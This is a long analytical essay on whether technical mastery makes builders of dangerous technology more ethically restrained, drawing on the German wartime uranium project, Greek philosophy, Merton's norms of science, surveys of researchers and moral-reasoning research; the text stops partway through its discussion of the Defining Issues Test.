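# Does technical mastery predict ethical restraint among the builders of dangerous technology?

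## The claim, its four premises, and what counts as restraint

Nuclear bombs, nerve gases and advanced AI systems all began as the work of unusually able scientists and engineers. Many people assume that such experts are the least likely to misuse what they make, because intelligence brings judgement, or training brings a sense of responsibility, or the field attracts decent people. A government or company that makes this assumption will put less effort into outside checks.

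In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a narrow version of the claim, limited to individuals who might carry out biological attacks. He wrote that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated", since a person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. He worries that AI will break this correlation by giving a virologist's ability to people who already have the motive.

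That claim is about people who act alone. Amodei does not argue for the much broader claim that the best technical talent will steer powerful technology towards good uses. In the same essay he says that misuse of AI by large, established actors to seize power probably deserves substantially more worry than misuse by individuals. He comes nearest to the broader claim when he writes that today's autocracies need human beings to carry out their orders, and that human beings often have limits to how inhumane they will be, but this applies to police officers and clerks as much as to scientists.

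The two claims need different evidence, partly because of the numbers involved. Suppose ten thousand people could make a certain pathogen and one in a thousand of them would like to use it. That leaves ten possible attackers, and a single one could carry out an attack, so safety from lone attackers requires that almost no expert is willing to attack. Now suppose a state wants a weapon that takes a hundred specialists to build, and a thousand people in the country qualify. The state can still fill every post if nine hundred of them refuse, so stopping the project through refusals requires almost every expert to say no.

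The incentives also differ. Amodei's virologist would lose his career by committing mass murder, whereas an employee of a weapons laboratory keeps his by doing his job. So even if murderous experts are rare, their rarity is weak evidence about how experts respond to a request from a ministry or an employer.

### The argument from character

Spelled out, the broader claim is an argument with four premises. It can go by the name of the argument from character.

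1. The skill premise: only people with rare technical mastery can build the dangerous thing.
2. The disposition premise: people with that mastery are more inclined to ethical restraint than others.
3. The persistence premise: the inclination survives inside a project, under loyalty, secrecy, ambition and competition.
4. The effect premise: when able people hold back, the outcome changes.

The conclusion is that society can rely on the character of frontier builders to prevent misuse.

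Technical mastery means skill at the top of a technical field, shown by what a person can make or discover and not by rank or schooling alone. A frontier builder is anyone who helps create a technology at the limit of what is now possible, whether in a state project, a company or a university. The two groups only partly overlap, since a large project employs many frontier builders of ordinary skill, and some masters of a field never work on its dangerous applications. Ethical restraint means refusing, limiting, delaying or openly opposing work one is able to do, because it may harm others.

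The argument from character needs all four premises. The claim about lone attackers hardly depends on two of them, persistence and effect, because a would-be poisoner has no project to wear down his scruples and no colleague waiting to take his place. So someone can consistently accept Amodei's remark and reject the argument from character.

The best evidence for the skill premise would be well-funded programmes that stalled because they lacked a few gifted people. Successes by people with ordinary training would count against it, as would tools that can replace an expert. Amodei reports that AI models are probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a general science or engineering degree through the whole process of producing a bioweapon. If he is right, the premise may have been true in the twentieth century but now be going out of date. Under the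 premise, mastery is also necessary but not sufficient, since a programme can have brilliant people and still lack money or factories.

Testing the disposition premise requires comparing how often people with mastery hold back with how often other people do when they have a similar chance to do harm. Lists of conscientious or callous physicists can neither establish nor refute the premise, because they don't make that comparison. The comparison is difficult because people without mastery seldom get the chance to do such harm.

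Testing the persistence premise requires following the same people over time to see whether those who had doubts at the start acted on them once they had colleagues, a salary and a deadline. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Allied bomb project in 1944, is the usual example of someone who did, and his case is interesting because so many others stayed. Because even an admirable refusal can change nothing, testing the effect premise requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, including whether a replacement was available, whether the schedule slipped and whether a rival finished first.

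### What restraint looks like, and what merely resembles it

A person who objects to the work can leave it or stay and protest, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Restraint also includes refusing to join, withholding results, and setting conditions, as when a researcher agrees to build a reactor but not a weapon.

The Second World War has examples of most of these. Max von Laue, a Nobel laureate who stayed in Germany, did no research on fission. In occupied Paris, a German group working at Frédéric Joliot-Curie's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, learned little from it. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, writing in *The New York Review of Books*, attributes this to Joliot-Curie's membership of the Resistance and to a German intermediary, Wolfgang Gentner, who protected him. On the Allied side, Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, describes scientists who openly opposed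 using the bomb on Japan, others who tried to warn a Japanese colleague, and others who felt deep remorse afterwards. Opposing the bomb's use counts as voice, but remorse doesn't count as restraint because it comes after the work is finished.

There are four other reasons a skilled person might not build a weapon. They may be unable to, they may judge that the work would cost too much or take too long, they may fear punishment for failing or for succeeding, or nobody may have asked them, so they never had to decide. None of these reasons is discreditable, but none supports the disposition premise, because each would apply equally to someone who cared nothing for the victims.

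Holding back from dangerous work counts as restraint if the person believed the work was possible, had a real choice, and was influenced by the harm it could do to others. Belief matters here because a chemist who is convinced that a poison cannot exist has nothing to refuse, even if the chemist is wrong. Concern for others need not be the only motive, since people can have several reasons for the same choice.

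### A hard case: the German uranium project

The German wartime work on uranium is a good test of the definition because its scientists had undisputed mastery, they built no bomb, and some of them later suggested that this was to their credit. In *War on Heisenberg*, the biochemist Max Perutz asked whether they made no bomb "because they wouldn't or because they couldn't".

The project began with offers from scientists. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. On 24 April 1939, more than four months before the war, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German army that fission would probably yield an explosive many orders of magnitude stronger than existing ones, and that the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage". The physicist Amand Lucas, who quotes the letter in Europhysics News (2007), adds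 that Harteck was not a Nazi sympathiser. When the war began, Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and drew about a hundred scientists into a loose network of research groups.

Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, was the most eminent of them. In his first secret report, in December 1939, he told the army that the only route to such explosives was nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. In July 1940 his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker realized that a reactor would produce a new element that could also serve as an explosive. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, drew partly on papers that Soviet forces took in 1945 for his study *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005). He describes a 1941 patent application in which Weizsäcker explained how to use a reactor's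 products as an explosive. Walker concludes that Heisenberg's circle knew perfectly well that they were working on two paths to a bomb, and that they were "clearly ambivalent" about it.

A 150-page report then urged Army Ordnance to move to industrial production. It declined because Germany had urgent military needs, materials were scarce, and a bomb was a distant prospect. The work stayed at laboratory scale for the rest of the war. Heisenberg's last reactor had never sustained a chain reaction when American troops reached it in April 1945.

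British intelligence held ten of the scientists, Laue among them, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946, and secretly recorded them. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* reproduces the report for 6 and 7 August, when the prisoners learned of Hiroshima. Within hours they were arguing about why they had not built a bomb themselves. Weizsäcker thought it was because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn answered, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed." Heisenberg said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be building an engine (their word for a reactor) and not a bomb.

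Heisenberg also said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend that the government put 120,000 men on the job. He meant the courage to ask for an enormous gamble and answer for the result, not a moral objection to the work. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, said more bluntly that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and got nothing, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off".

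Bagge also remembered a meeting in Berlin on 8 September 1939. Someone had asked whether one ought to do such a thing, and the physicist Walther Bothe had replied, "Gentlemen, it must be done." Weizsäcker objected that half of those present had been against it. Harteck said that a third of those who understood the matter had spoken against it, along with everyone who did not understand it. Later, alone with a colleague, Bagge said it was absurd for Weizsäcker to claim that he had not wanted success. "That may be so in his case," Bagge said, "but not for all of us."

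The journalist Robert Jungk argued in a 1956 bestseller that the German physicists held back from building a bomb, and the writer Thomas Powers argued it again in 1993. The best support for this view is Heisenberg's later testimony. In 1967 he told Joseph Ermenc, in *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*, that he and his colleagues had deliberately asked for little money when they met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942. They wanted enough for a reactor and were afraid that someone would order a bomb. "We definitely did not want to get into this bomb business," he said. But he added that he did not want to idealise this, since "we did this also for our personal safety". He explained that using thousands of workers without producing a weapon could have had very disagreeable consequences for the physicists.

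Heisenberg also visited his old mentor Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945) Myths and Facts*, accepts Heisenberg's explanation that he wanted to ask whether the world's few nuclear physicists might agree not to build nuclear weapons. Bohr broke off the conversation as soon as the subject came up. If Gottstein is right, the visit was a risky attempt at restraint. Gottstein was a former colleague of Heisenberg's and heard the explanation from him in person, so his account deserves attention but also some caution.

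*Bomb Apologetics*, by Jeremy Bernstein and David Cassidy, bases its case that the German physicists failed on what Heisenberg told Hahn about the critical mass on the night of Hiroshima. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction; in a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they split another nucleus. Heisenberg reasoned that each fission releases two neutrons, so about 80 doublings give 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between fissions. If it moves at random for 80 steps, it ends up about 6 × √80, or 54, centimetres from where it began, so he concluded that the lump must have that radius. He put its weight at about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy recalculated the weight as 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry.

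The method is wrong even if the arithmetic is right, because it calculates how far a chain of fissions spreads instead of whether fission produces more neutrons than escape. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had treated the problem correctly in 1940, but their data were poor and their estimate of the critical mass, about a pound, was far too low. According to Lucas, that low estimate helped win the British project its high priority, and the German overestimate led Germany to give the bomb a low one.

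Heisenberg's blunder may not show that he was unable to do the calculation. He told Hahn that he had never worked the figure out, because he had never believed that anyone could get pure uranium-235. Eight days later he gave his colleagues the outline of a proper calculation. According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, took the two attempts together as proof that Heisenberg had not been working on a bomb. Bethe reasoned that Heisenberg had lacked a crucial number that he could have derived if he had tried. This inference seems sound, but it doesn't explain why Heisenberg hadn't tried. He might have been frightened of the answer or thought it had no practical use, and the explanation he gave Hahn was the second.

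Historians still disagree about how much the Germans understood. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Mark Walker attributes much of the confusion at Farm Hall to missing information and wounded pride. He also argues that by the summer of 1942 neither Heisenberg nor anyone in Britain or the United States had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a 2025 review of the book, Cameron Reed rejects that comparison because British and American reports had dealt with critical mass, yield and premature detonation by the end of 1941. Reed also thinks the dispute is largely pointless, because building a bomb takes vastly more than calculating a critical mass and a German bomb was always a remote prospect.

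The timing of the army's decision is stronger evidence here than the physics. Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) shows that Army Ordnance alone ruled out industrial production, more than half a year before the meeting with Speer. So a modest request for money in June 1942, whatever the reason for it, did not stop a German bomb. Walker finds no documents to support the claim that the scientists wilfully hindered the work. He also finds the claim implausible, because they had no reason to prevent something they knew could not happen before the war ended. Heisenberg did not play down the possibility to officials either. In a February 1942 lecture to them, presented in Physics Today's *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, he showed that he understood the basic ways of obtaining material for a bomb. He said in 1967 that he and his colleagues had to mention bombs to protect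 themselves in case the Americans dropped one.

By the definition used here, the group's conduct does not count as ethical restraint. The best description is that nobody ever asked them to build a bomb, and that prudence and fear gave them reasons to be content with that. Heisenberg came close to saying so when he wrote in 1947 that German physicists "were spared the decision". Gottstein, defending him, likewise rules out moral scruples, sabotage and incompetence as explanations and speaks of relief. The relief may have been real. We do not know what Heisenberg would have done if given an order and a budget, and he probably did not know either.

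Individual scientists responded differently to the Nazi regime. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes Peierls contrasting Heisenberg with Laue, who kept out of sight and reputedly never left the house without something in each hand, so that he could not give the Hitler salute. Peierls thought that life would not have suited Heisenberg, who wanted to remain a leader in science. Heisenberg's ambition did the damage that the persistence premise says ambition will not do. Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Berlin institute, faced an actual choice in 1939, when the authorities made German citizenship a condition of keeping his post. He refused and went to Cornell University. This was exit, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether he was refusing to build weapons or refusing to give up his Dutch citizenship.

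Hahn's biography makes it hard to think of restraint as a fixed trait that some scientists have and others lack. He told the British officer at Farm Hall that he had once thought of suicide over what his discovery might lead to, and he told his colleagues that he had wanted to propose sinking all the world's uranium in the ocean. Yet *The German Uranium Project* records that he had worked on poison gas under the chemist Fritz Haber in the First World War.

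The case also bears on the effect premise, because restraint does not slow a rival who cannot see it or cannot believe it. Fear of a German bomb drove the Allied effort, and that fear did not depend on what Heisenberg privately wanted. Reed observes that even if Heisenberg had come to Copenhagen with a sincere message that the Germans were not building a bomb, the Allies would probably have treated it as disinformation and worked harder.

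### How far historical cases can be trusted

The Farm Hall recordings are unusually intimate evidence, but they have not ended the argument. The historian of science Ryan Dahn explains why in *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022). The British recorded onto shellac discs and reused them, so nobody can now hear the tone in which Weizsäcker said "on principle". They transcribed only what they thought important, mostly technical talk, and apart from a few passages only the English translation survives. Powers and his fiercest opponent, the historian Paul Lawrence Rose, both read the transcripts as confirming what they already believed. Jungk admitted late in life that his book was an example of wishful thinking.

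The participants had good reason to clean up their stories. In 1957 two of them, Bagge and Kurt Diebner, published a version of Bagge's Farm Hall diary. According to Dahn, they had edited it to suggest that nobody had thought seriously about a bomb. In the original, Bagge complained that some of the best physicists had done nothing to help separate uranium-235. Even Laue, who had nothing to hide, was inconsistent. On 7 August 1945 he wrote to his son that basically none of them had wanted to put such a weapon into Hitler's hands. In 1959 he recalled how his colleagues, led by Weizsäcker, had worked out their account over meals at Farm Hall, and wrote: "I did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view."

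Another problem is how cases get selected. Historians and playwrights return to Heisenberg because he was famous and the stakes were enormous. The British recorded nine of about a hundred participants, chosen for their importance. It is much harder to find out what the other ninety or so thought about their work, and they may have been more typical.

Refusals are harder still to find. A physicist who received a vague invitation in 1942, guessed what it was for and replied that he was too busy would have left at most a polite letter in somebody's file. He never learned the secrets, so no intelligence officer would have questioned him. Debye's departure is on record largely because he ran an institute that the army wanted. This gap makes frontier builders look more compliant than they were. Other accounts may make them look more restrained, because a scientist whose project failed can easily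 claim afterwards to have held back and is unlikely to be proved wrong. There is no good way to tell which error is larger, so comparing the numbers of famous refusers and famous collaborators would mean very little.

Documents from the time deserve more weight than memoirs, and choices that someone actually faced deserve more than choices imagined later. Acts that required personal sacrifice also deserve more weight. By these standards, the letter Harteck and Groth sent in April 1939 counts for more than anything Harteck or his colleagues said at Farm Hall. They wrote it in peacetime, on their own initiative, before they had anything to excuse.

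## Whether scientific skill brings moral qualities with it

Harteck and Groth understood fission better than almost anyone in Germany, and in their letter to the army they described it accurately and eagerly offered a weapon. People can evidently have mastery and honesty without restraint. The disposition premise implies that lack of restraint is less common among masters of a field than among other people, and if so there should be a reason. Being good at science might already include some kind of moral goodness, research might make people more conscientious over the years, or conscientious people might be the ones who take it up.

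### Skill as a power to do opposite things

Greek philosophers had already attacked the idea that skill is a kind of goodness. In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926), Socrates questions Hippias, a travelling teacher who is proud of his arithmetic. Hippias agrees that he could say what three times seven hundred is faster and better than anyone, and Socrates asks who could lie about it best. An ignorant man who wanted to lie might give the right answer, 2,100, by accident, while Hippias could give a wrong answer every time. The person best able to tell the truth about a calculation is therefore also best able to lie about it, and Hippias has to admit that the same is true of geometry and astronomy.

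In the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates extends the argument to physical harm and theft. He says that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, and that whoever knows best how to protect people from a disease is also best at giving it to them undetected. Polemarchus has been defending the view that a just man is useful for keeping money safe. He agrees that an expert at guarding money is also an expert at stealing it, and then complains that he no longer knows what he meant.

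Both conversations reach absurd conclusions. Hippias sensibly objects that the law is harsher on people who do harm on purpose, yet the dialogue concludes that only a good man does wrong voluntarily, which Socrates says he cannot accept. Stefou, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, defends the dialogue by arguing that the just man refuses to do wrong because he does not want to. On that reading, the just man is able to do wrong, as any skilled person is, but prefers not to, and he did not get that preference from learning arithmetic.

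Aristotle made this a general doctrine. In Book IX of the *Metaphysics* he contrasts powers that produce only one kind of effect, as heat can only warm things, with powers that rest on knowledge and can produce opposite effects. A doctor who understands health also understands its absence, so medicine can make people well or ill. He later adds that desire or choice must determine which the doctor does.

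Aristotle did think that practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live, was different from other intellectual abilities. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he separates it from craft by looking at deliberate mistakes. A teacher who misspells a word on purpose to show the class an error is a better speller than one who does it by accident. But someone who is cruel on purpose is worse than someone who is cruel by accident, and the deliberate cruelty doesn't show any mastery of kindness. Practical wisdom does require cleverness, which for Aristotle is the ability to find the means to any goal, but a villain can be clever too.

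These arguments show that knowing how to cure people does not include being unwilling to poison them. They do not rule out the disposition premise, which is about how often people with mastery hold back. Doctors could be both the most capable poisoners and the least inclined to poison anyone. Something other than medical knowledge would then have to explain their restraint, such as how doctors train or who chooses to become one.

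### The case that research forms character

Two British writers with scientific training, C. P. Snow and Jacob Bronowski, made the best-known case that scientific work brings moral qualities with it. Snow was a physicist who became a novelist and a government adviser. In *The Two Cultures* (1959) he wrote that in moral matters scientists were by and large "the soundest group of intellectuals we have", and he thought the nature of science itself was the reason. This is at least the right kind of claim, since it compares scientists with other intellectuals, but the evidence was thin. In "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science", a speech to American scientists in December 1960, Snow said he was ready to bet that scientists divorced less often than other people of similar education and income, but admitted that he didn't have the figures.

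In the same speech, Snow rejected the view that scientists only make tools and politicians decide how to use them. He argued first that the search for truth is a moral discipline, because a scientist has to submit to the evidence every day. He also argued that scientists know certain things, including what nuclear weapons can do, earlier and more surely than other people, and that this knowledge is bound to affect how they act unless they are unusually weak or wicked.

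Bronowski was a mathematician who had gone to Nagasaki in 1945 to study the effects of the bomb. *Science and Human Values* (1956), based on lectures he gave in 1953, makes a more careful argument than Snow's. It says that scientists build on one another's reports, so they have to be able to believe them. They also need people who will contradict eminent colleagues, and the colleagues have to tolerate it. A community that wants to find things out must therefore value truthfulness, independence, dissent and tolerance. Bronowski thought these values grew out of scientific practice because it could not continue without them. He did not think that scientists start out more virtuous than other people.

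Neither man fully explained how honesty in research leads to restraint over weapons. A fair reconstruction is that a young scientist learns to report results that contradict her own theory, and after enough years this honesty becomes a habit outside the laboratory too. When a ministry asks her to work on a weapon, she examines what it will do as honestly as she would an experiment and doesn't settle for official reassurances. Because she sees the harm clearly, she refuses or protests.

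It is plausible that scientific work makes people scrupulous, although they can be scrupulous about data and careless about everything else. The argument that experts are better able to see the harm is stronger. Mastery makes informed refusal possible, because people can't object to a danger they don't understand, and sometimes only experts understand it. Otto Hahn's horror at what his discovery might lead to depended on knowing what fission was.

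The argument fails at its last step, from seeing the harm to refusing. A chemist can honestly report the concentration at which a gas kills, and that honesty makes him more useful to an army that wants to use the gas. For an accurate view of the harm to lead him to refuse, he must also care about the victims. Snow implicitly assumes that he will, with an exception for the weak and the wicked. But then the refusal comes from ordinary decency, to which scientists have no special claim.

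Truthfulness can even work against restraint. A physicist who wants to keep a weapon from a dictator might do best to hide a result, or to tell officials that the project looks hopeless when it doesn't. If Heisenberg had really set out to discourage Speer, his restraint would have required him to be less than candid.

Bronowski's argument is more convincing about independence than about honesty. Someone used to contradicting professors may find it easier to voice an objection to a general. But that habit would only make people readier to act on objections they already have. Snow himself worried that scientists in government service could become like soldiers, whose duty is to obey.

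### Merton's answer

The sociologist Robert Merton offered a different explanation of scientists' honesty well before Snow and Bronowski wrote. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described an "ethos of science", the values and norms that scientists treat as binding on one another, and named four norms. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it. "Communism", which later writers usually call communalism, means that discoveries belong to everyone and the discoverer gets only recognition. Disinterestedness means not bending one's work to suit private interests, and organised scepticism means suspending judgement until the evidence is in.

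Merton thought that fraud was almost absent from the history of science, though it has since turned out to be less rare than he supposed. People sometimes attributed the apparent rarity of fraud to scientists' personal qualities, which would mean that science recruits people of unusual integrity. Merton saw "no satisfactory evidence" for this and found it more plausible that the way science works was responsible. Other experts can check a scientist's results and have every reason to do so. He wrote that scientists are subject to "rigorous policing", perhaps more than people in any other field.

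On this account, scientists need no special motive to behave well. They may be curious, ambitious, or anxious to help humanity, but the institution controls them all in much the same way, because anyone caught cheating is punished. Merton therefore warned against equating disinterestedness with altruism. He also contrasted scientists with doctors and lawyers, whose clients cannot judge their work and are therefore easier to exploit. He expected more abuse of expert authority where scientists address the public directly and their peers can no longer control them.

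Merton argued that scrutiny explains the facts without any assumption about character. He had no measurements of anyone's integrity, so his argument does not prove that scientists are no more honest than other people. He also allowed that scientists absorb the norms to varying degrees, until the norms become part of their conscience. This is compatible with Bronowski's view that practicing science shapes people, but it applies only to the norms that scientists actually enforce, which are about knowledge.

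When peers check whether a result is true, they do not look into what anyone will use it for. If one laboratory reports that a new compound is lethal at a tiny dose and a second repeats the test and confirms it, both have met their obligations under all four norms. Universalism even tells scientists to ignore the character of the person making a claim. Merton's own example is that no Nazi racial decree can invalidate the Haber process for making ammonia. The process works whatever one thinks of Fritz Haber's poison gas. This is an excellent rule for finding out what is true, but a profession that follows it will honour people for their results and learn little about their scruples.

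Communalism is harder to reconcile with ethical restraint, because it requires scientists to share their discoveries. Merton cites Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist who left important findings unpublished. People admired his talent and perhaps his modesty, but Aldous Huxley thought there was something "selfish and anti-social" about him. Merton says that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive. Withholding a dangerous result is one of the plainest forms of ethical restraint, and doing so would violate the norm.

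Secrecy in weapons work removes much of the scrutiny that Merton relied on, because outside experts cannot check results they never see. A test explosion will still expose a bomb that doesn't work, so the builders have reason to be honest with each other about the physics, but they face no comparable test of the project's purpose.

Merton wrote that when a nation demands loyalty, a scientist can turn into "a man of war". He pointed to the manifesto that ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Haber, Max Planck and Paul Ehrlich, signed in 1914, and to the insults that French, German and English scholars then traded about each other's science. In a note he added after the war, he observed that Hiroshima had jolted many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work, which suggests that the scientific ethos had not already taught them to do so.

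### How far scientists hold these norms

Surveys can at least show whether scientists believe in Merton's norms. The largest, *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* (Brooker and Allum, 2024), analysed 2021 responses from 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe. Small majorities supported communalism, universalism and organised scepticism. Disinterestedness had less support. A small majority thought researchers should at least sometimes change their interests to get funding, and a larger one thought personal beliefs and values should at least sometimes influence intellectual work.

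For *Why researchers cut corners*, Brooker (2026) surveyed some of the same people again in late 2024, using twenty statements, five for each norm, and analysed 3,050 responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 4.72 for organised scepticism, 4.08 for universalism and 3.98 for communalism. Answers to the five statements on disinterestedness correlated too weakly to form a scale, so there is no average for that norm. Even for the other norms, answers to statements on the same norm were only loosely correlated. Scientists may not distinguish the norms as clearly as Merton did in his essay, or the statements may have been poor.

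Smaller surveys had similar results. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* (Bray and von Storch, 2014) surveyed 286 climate scientists, who strongly favoured sharing data and materials but were much more divided about whether they could keep early findings secret to secure credit. It also reports an earlier British survey in which 53 percent of academics said that personal beliefs and values influenced their intellectual work. So scientists do make exceptions to openness, but the exception in this survey protects the scientist's claim to a discovery rather than the public.

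Researchers who are more committed to the norms report somewhat better behaviour. Brooker and Allum asked about eight questionable practices, such as leaving out inconvenient findings or adding authors who had contributed too little. Researchers whose commitment to the norms was one standard deviation higher scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on these practices. This difference is small, but larger than those associated with training or written integrity policies. Differences between organisations accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation, and nearly all of the rest was between individuals.

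That last result seems to support an explanation based on character, but it does little to weaken Merton's, because the scrutiny he described comes from the whole profession and would not vary much between employers. Variation among individual scientists also doesn't show that scientists differ from other people, and no non-scientists took part.

The questions are a bigger problem. Brooker and Allum measured commitment to the norms with five statements. Researchers scored higher if they agreed that scientists should openly share new findings with colleagues and should always publish sound findings, and lower if they agreed that personal beliefs and values should influence intellectual work. A biologist who thinks that some findings are too dangerous to publish and that her conscience should decide which projects she takes on would lose marks on three of the five statements. This isn't a flaw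 in the survey, which was about research integrity, but it means that a high score is not evidence of ethical restraint and may even be slight evidence against it.

Schalin's *The Scientific Mind* (2025), which came closer to the question of use, repeated parts of a 1988 survey of members of Sigma Xi, an American scientific honour society. In 1988, 67 percent of respondents agreed that they felt responsible first to science and to new knowledge or products, ahead of the concerns of citizens. In 2025, 43 percent agreed. Schalin's tables show disagreement at about 20 percent in both years, while the neutral group grew from 12 to 35 percent. They don't support his description of a shift towards social concerns, with disagreement rising from 22 to 29 percent.

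Even the drop in agreement is weak evidence. Only 169 of the 1,432 people contacted replied, and nearly three quarters of those who replied were 60 or older. The James G. Martin Center, a conservative think tank on higher education, published the results with much political commentary. The statement is also ambiguous. Schalin notes that "the concerns of citizens" could mean political pressure, which scientists might be right to resist, or fear of something like an engineered virus, which they ought to share.

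Low response rates affect the larger surveys too. *Researchers on research integrity* (Allum, Reid and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of 7.2 percent for the 2021 survey, and researchers who care about integrity may well be more likely to answer questions about it. That would make scientists look more committed to the norms than they are.

Scientists also tend to think well of themselves. Of the researchers Allum and colleagues studied, 59 percent were very confident that their own work met high standards of integrity, but only 37 percent had complete or a great deal of confidence in their organisation's ability to maintain such standards. Almost a third thought their organisation should not oversee the quality of their research at all. *Normative dissonance in science*, a 2007 study of 3,247 American scientists with public health funding, found that most subscribed to the norms of science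 but, on average, thought other scientists broke those norms more than they kept them. In *Bounded research ethicality*, researchers compared themselves with colleagues on a list of good practices that included trying not to harm people, animals or the environment in their research. They rated themselves above others in their field, and their field above other fields. Most of them cannot be above average unless a few are very bad, so a scientist's assurance that he or his colleagues are unusually responsible should not count for much.

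### Shapin and the morally ordinary scientist

The belief that science makes people good has a long history, and for much of that history people had better reasons to hold it than they do now. Shapin, in *The Virtue of Scientific Thinking*, traces it to a time when natural philosophers saw nature as a book written by God. Studying an insect's eye was a way to learn about its designer, so research was close to worship. For this reason, the chemist Robert Boyle worked in his laboratory on Sundays. Mathematicians mostly made no such claim, since they were trying to predict Jupiter's position rather than explain its purpose.

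David Hume undermined the connection between scientific skill and moral qualities in the 1730s by arguing that no one can deduce what ought to be from what is. In 1917 the sociologist Max Weber told students in Munich that only some "big children" in science departments still expected science to reveal the meaning of the world. If nature contains no moral lessons, studying it gives scientists no special moral knowledge.

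Shapin also notes that by the middle of the twentieth century there were far more scientists, and that science had become a salaried job, often in a company or a government laboratory with military ties. Darwin, by contrast, never drew a salary for his research. After Hiroshima, many scientists argued that they should not be thought worse than anyone else, and some said that they had followed the orders of a democratic government. This defence treats the scientist as an ordinary citizen doing a job, a very different figure from Boyle, and it gives society no reason to expect more restraint from scientists than from other employees.

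In *The Scientific Life* (2008), Shapin uses the phrase "the moral equivalence of the scientist" for the view that scientists are morally no different from other people. Labinger (2009) explains in a review of the book that Shapin doesn't accept the simple story in which everyone thought scientists were virtuous until the Second World War and nobody did afterwards. Plenty of people disagreed with each view when it was supposedly dominant. Shapin's history is mainly evidence of what people believed about scientists, which is different from what scientists were like.

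Shapin nevertheless thinks that giving up on scientific virtue would be a mistake, because surveillance cannot remove the need for trust. If scientists are no more disinterested than bankers, he argues, then we should police them like bankers, and some regulation makes sense. But somebody who trusted no scientist at all would have to do the science themselves and then persuade everyone else to believe it. Outside scrutiny of a weapons plant or an AI company also depends on trust, since the inspectors will be experts whose word other people have to take.

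For his book, Shapin also interviewed investors in new technology companies and found that they give considerable attention to the character of the people who will lead a project. Labinger, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, was unimpressed and thought this part of the book was basically about money. He has a point, because an investor mainly needs to know whether a founder will work hard, report bad news and not waste the funds, and a person who does all of this could still build something terrible.

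The virtue Shapin defends is mostly trustworthiness about one's findings, which falls well short of the disposition premise. It still has some bearing on restraint, because people outside a secret or highly technical project often cannot tell that it is dangerous unless an expert inside it is both truthful and willing to speak.

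## What research finds about ability, moral reasoning and conduct

Neither C. P. Snow's claims about scientists' morals nor Robert Merton's about their integrity rested on measurements. Psychologists have since collected a great deal of data on moral reasoning and conduct, though hardly any of it concerns weapons. Nobody seems to have compared how often masters of a field and other people refuse harmful work when they get the chance. Anyone defending the disposition premise with data therefore has to combine research on whether abler people reason better about moral problems with research on whether people who reason better about them also behave better.

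Researchers usually express such relationships as a correlation, written r. A correlation of 0 means that a person's score on one measure doesn't help predict their score on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the differences between people that the relationship accounts for, so r = 0.2 accounts for 4 percent. That is a small share, but 0.2 is about average for findings in social psychology.

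### How the Defining Issues Test works

Much of the research on moral reasoning goes back to Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who asked people to solve moral dilemmas and explain their answers. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Kohlberg cared more about the explanation than the answer. He sorted explanations into six stages on three levels, from self-interest, through respect for law and social roles, to "postconventional" reasoning, in which people judge whether the laws themselves are fair.

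In 1974 the psychologist James Rest and his colleagues published the Defining Issues Test (DIT), a multiple-choice alternative to Kohlberg's interview. They doubted that people can explain how they reach moral judgements, any more than a three-year-old can explain the grammar she uses. But they thought people would recognise a convincing argument that they could not have produced themselves.

*DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) introduced a revised version of the Defining Issues Test with five stories. In one, famine has struck a village in northern India and Mustaq Singh's family is close to starving. A rich man is hoarding food until the price rises, and Mustaq thinks about stealing a small amount that the owner would probably never miss. The test-taker says on a seven-point scale whether he should do it, then rates twelve questions by how much they matter to the decision and ranks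 the four most important.

Some of the questions concern personal ties and interests, such as whether it is only natural for a loving father to steal for his family. Others concern social order ("Shouldn't the community's laws be upheld?") or the principles behind it ("What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?"). One question, about whether the "epitome of eating" is reconcilable with the guilt of stealing, is nonsense included to catch people who pick whatever sounds most sophisticated.

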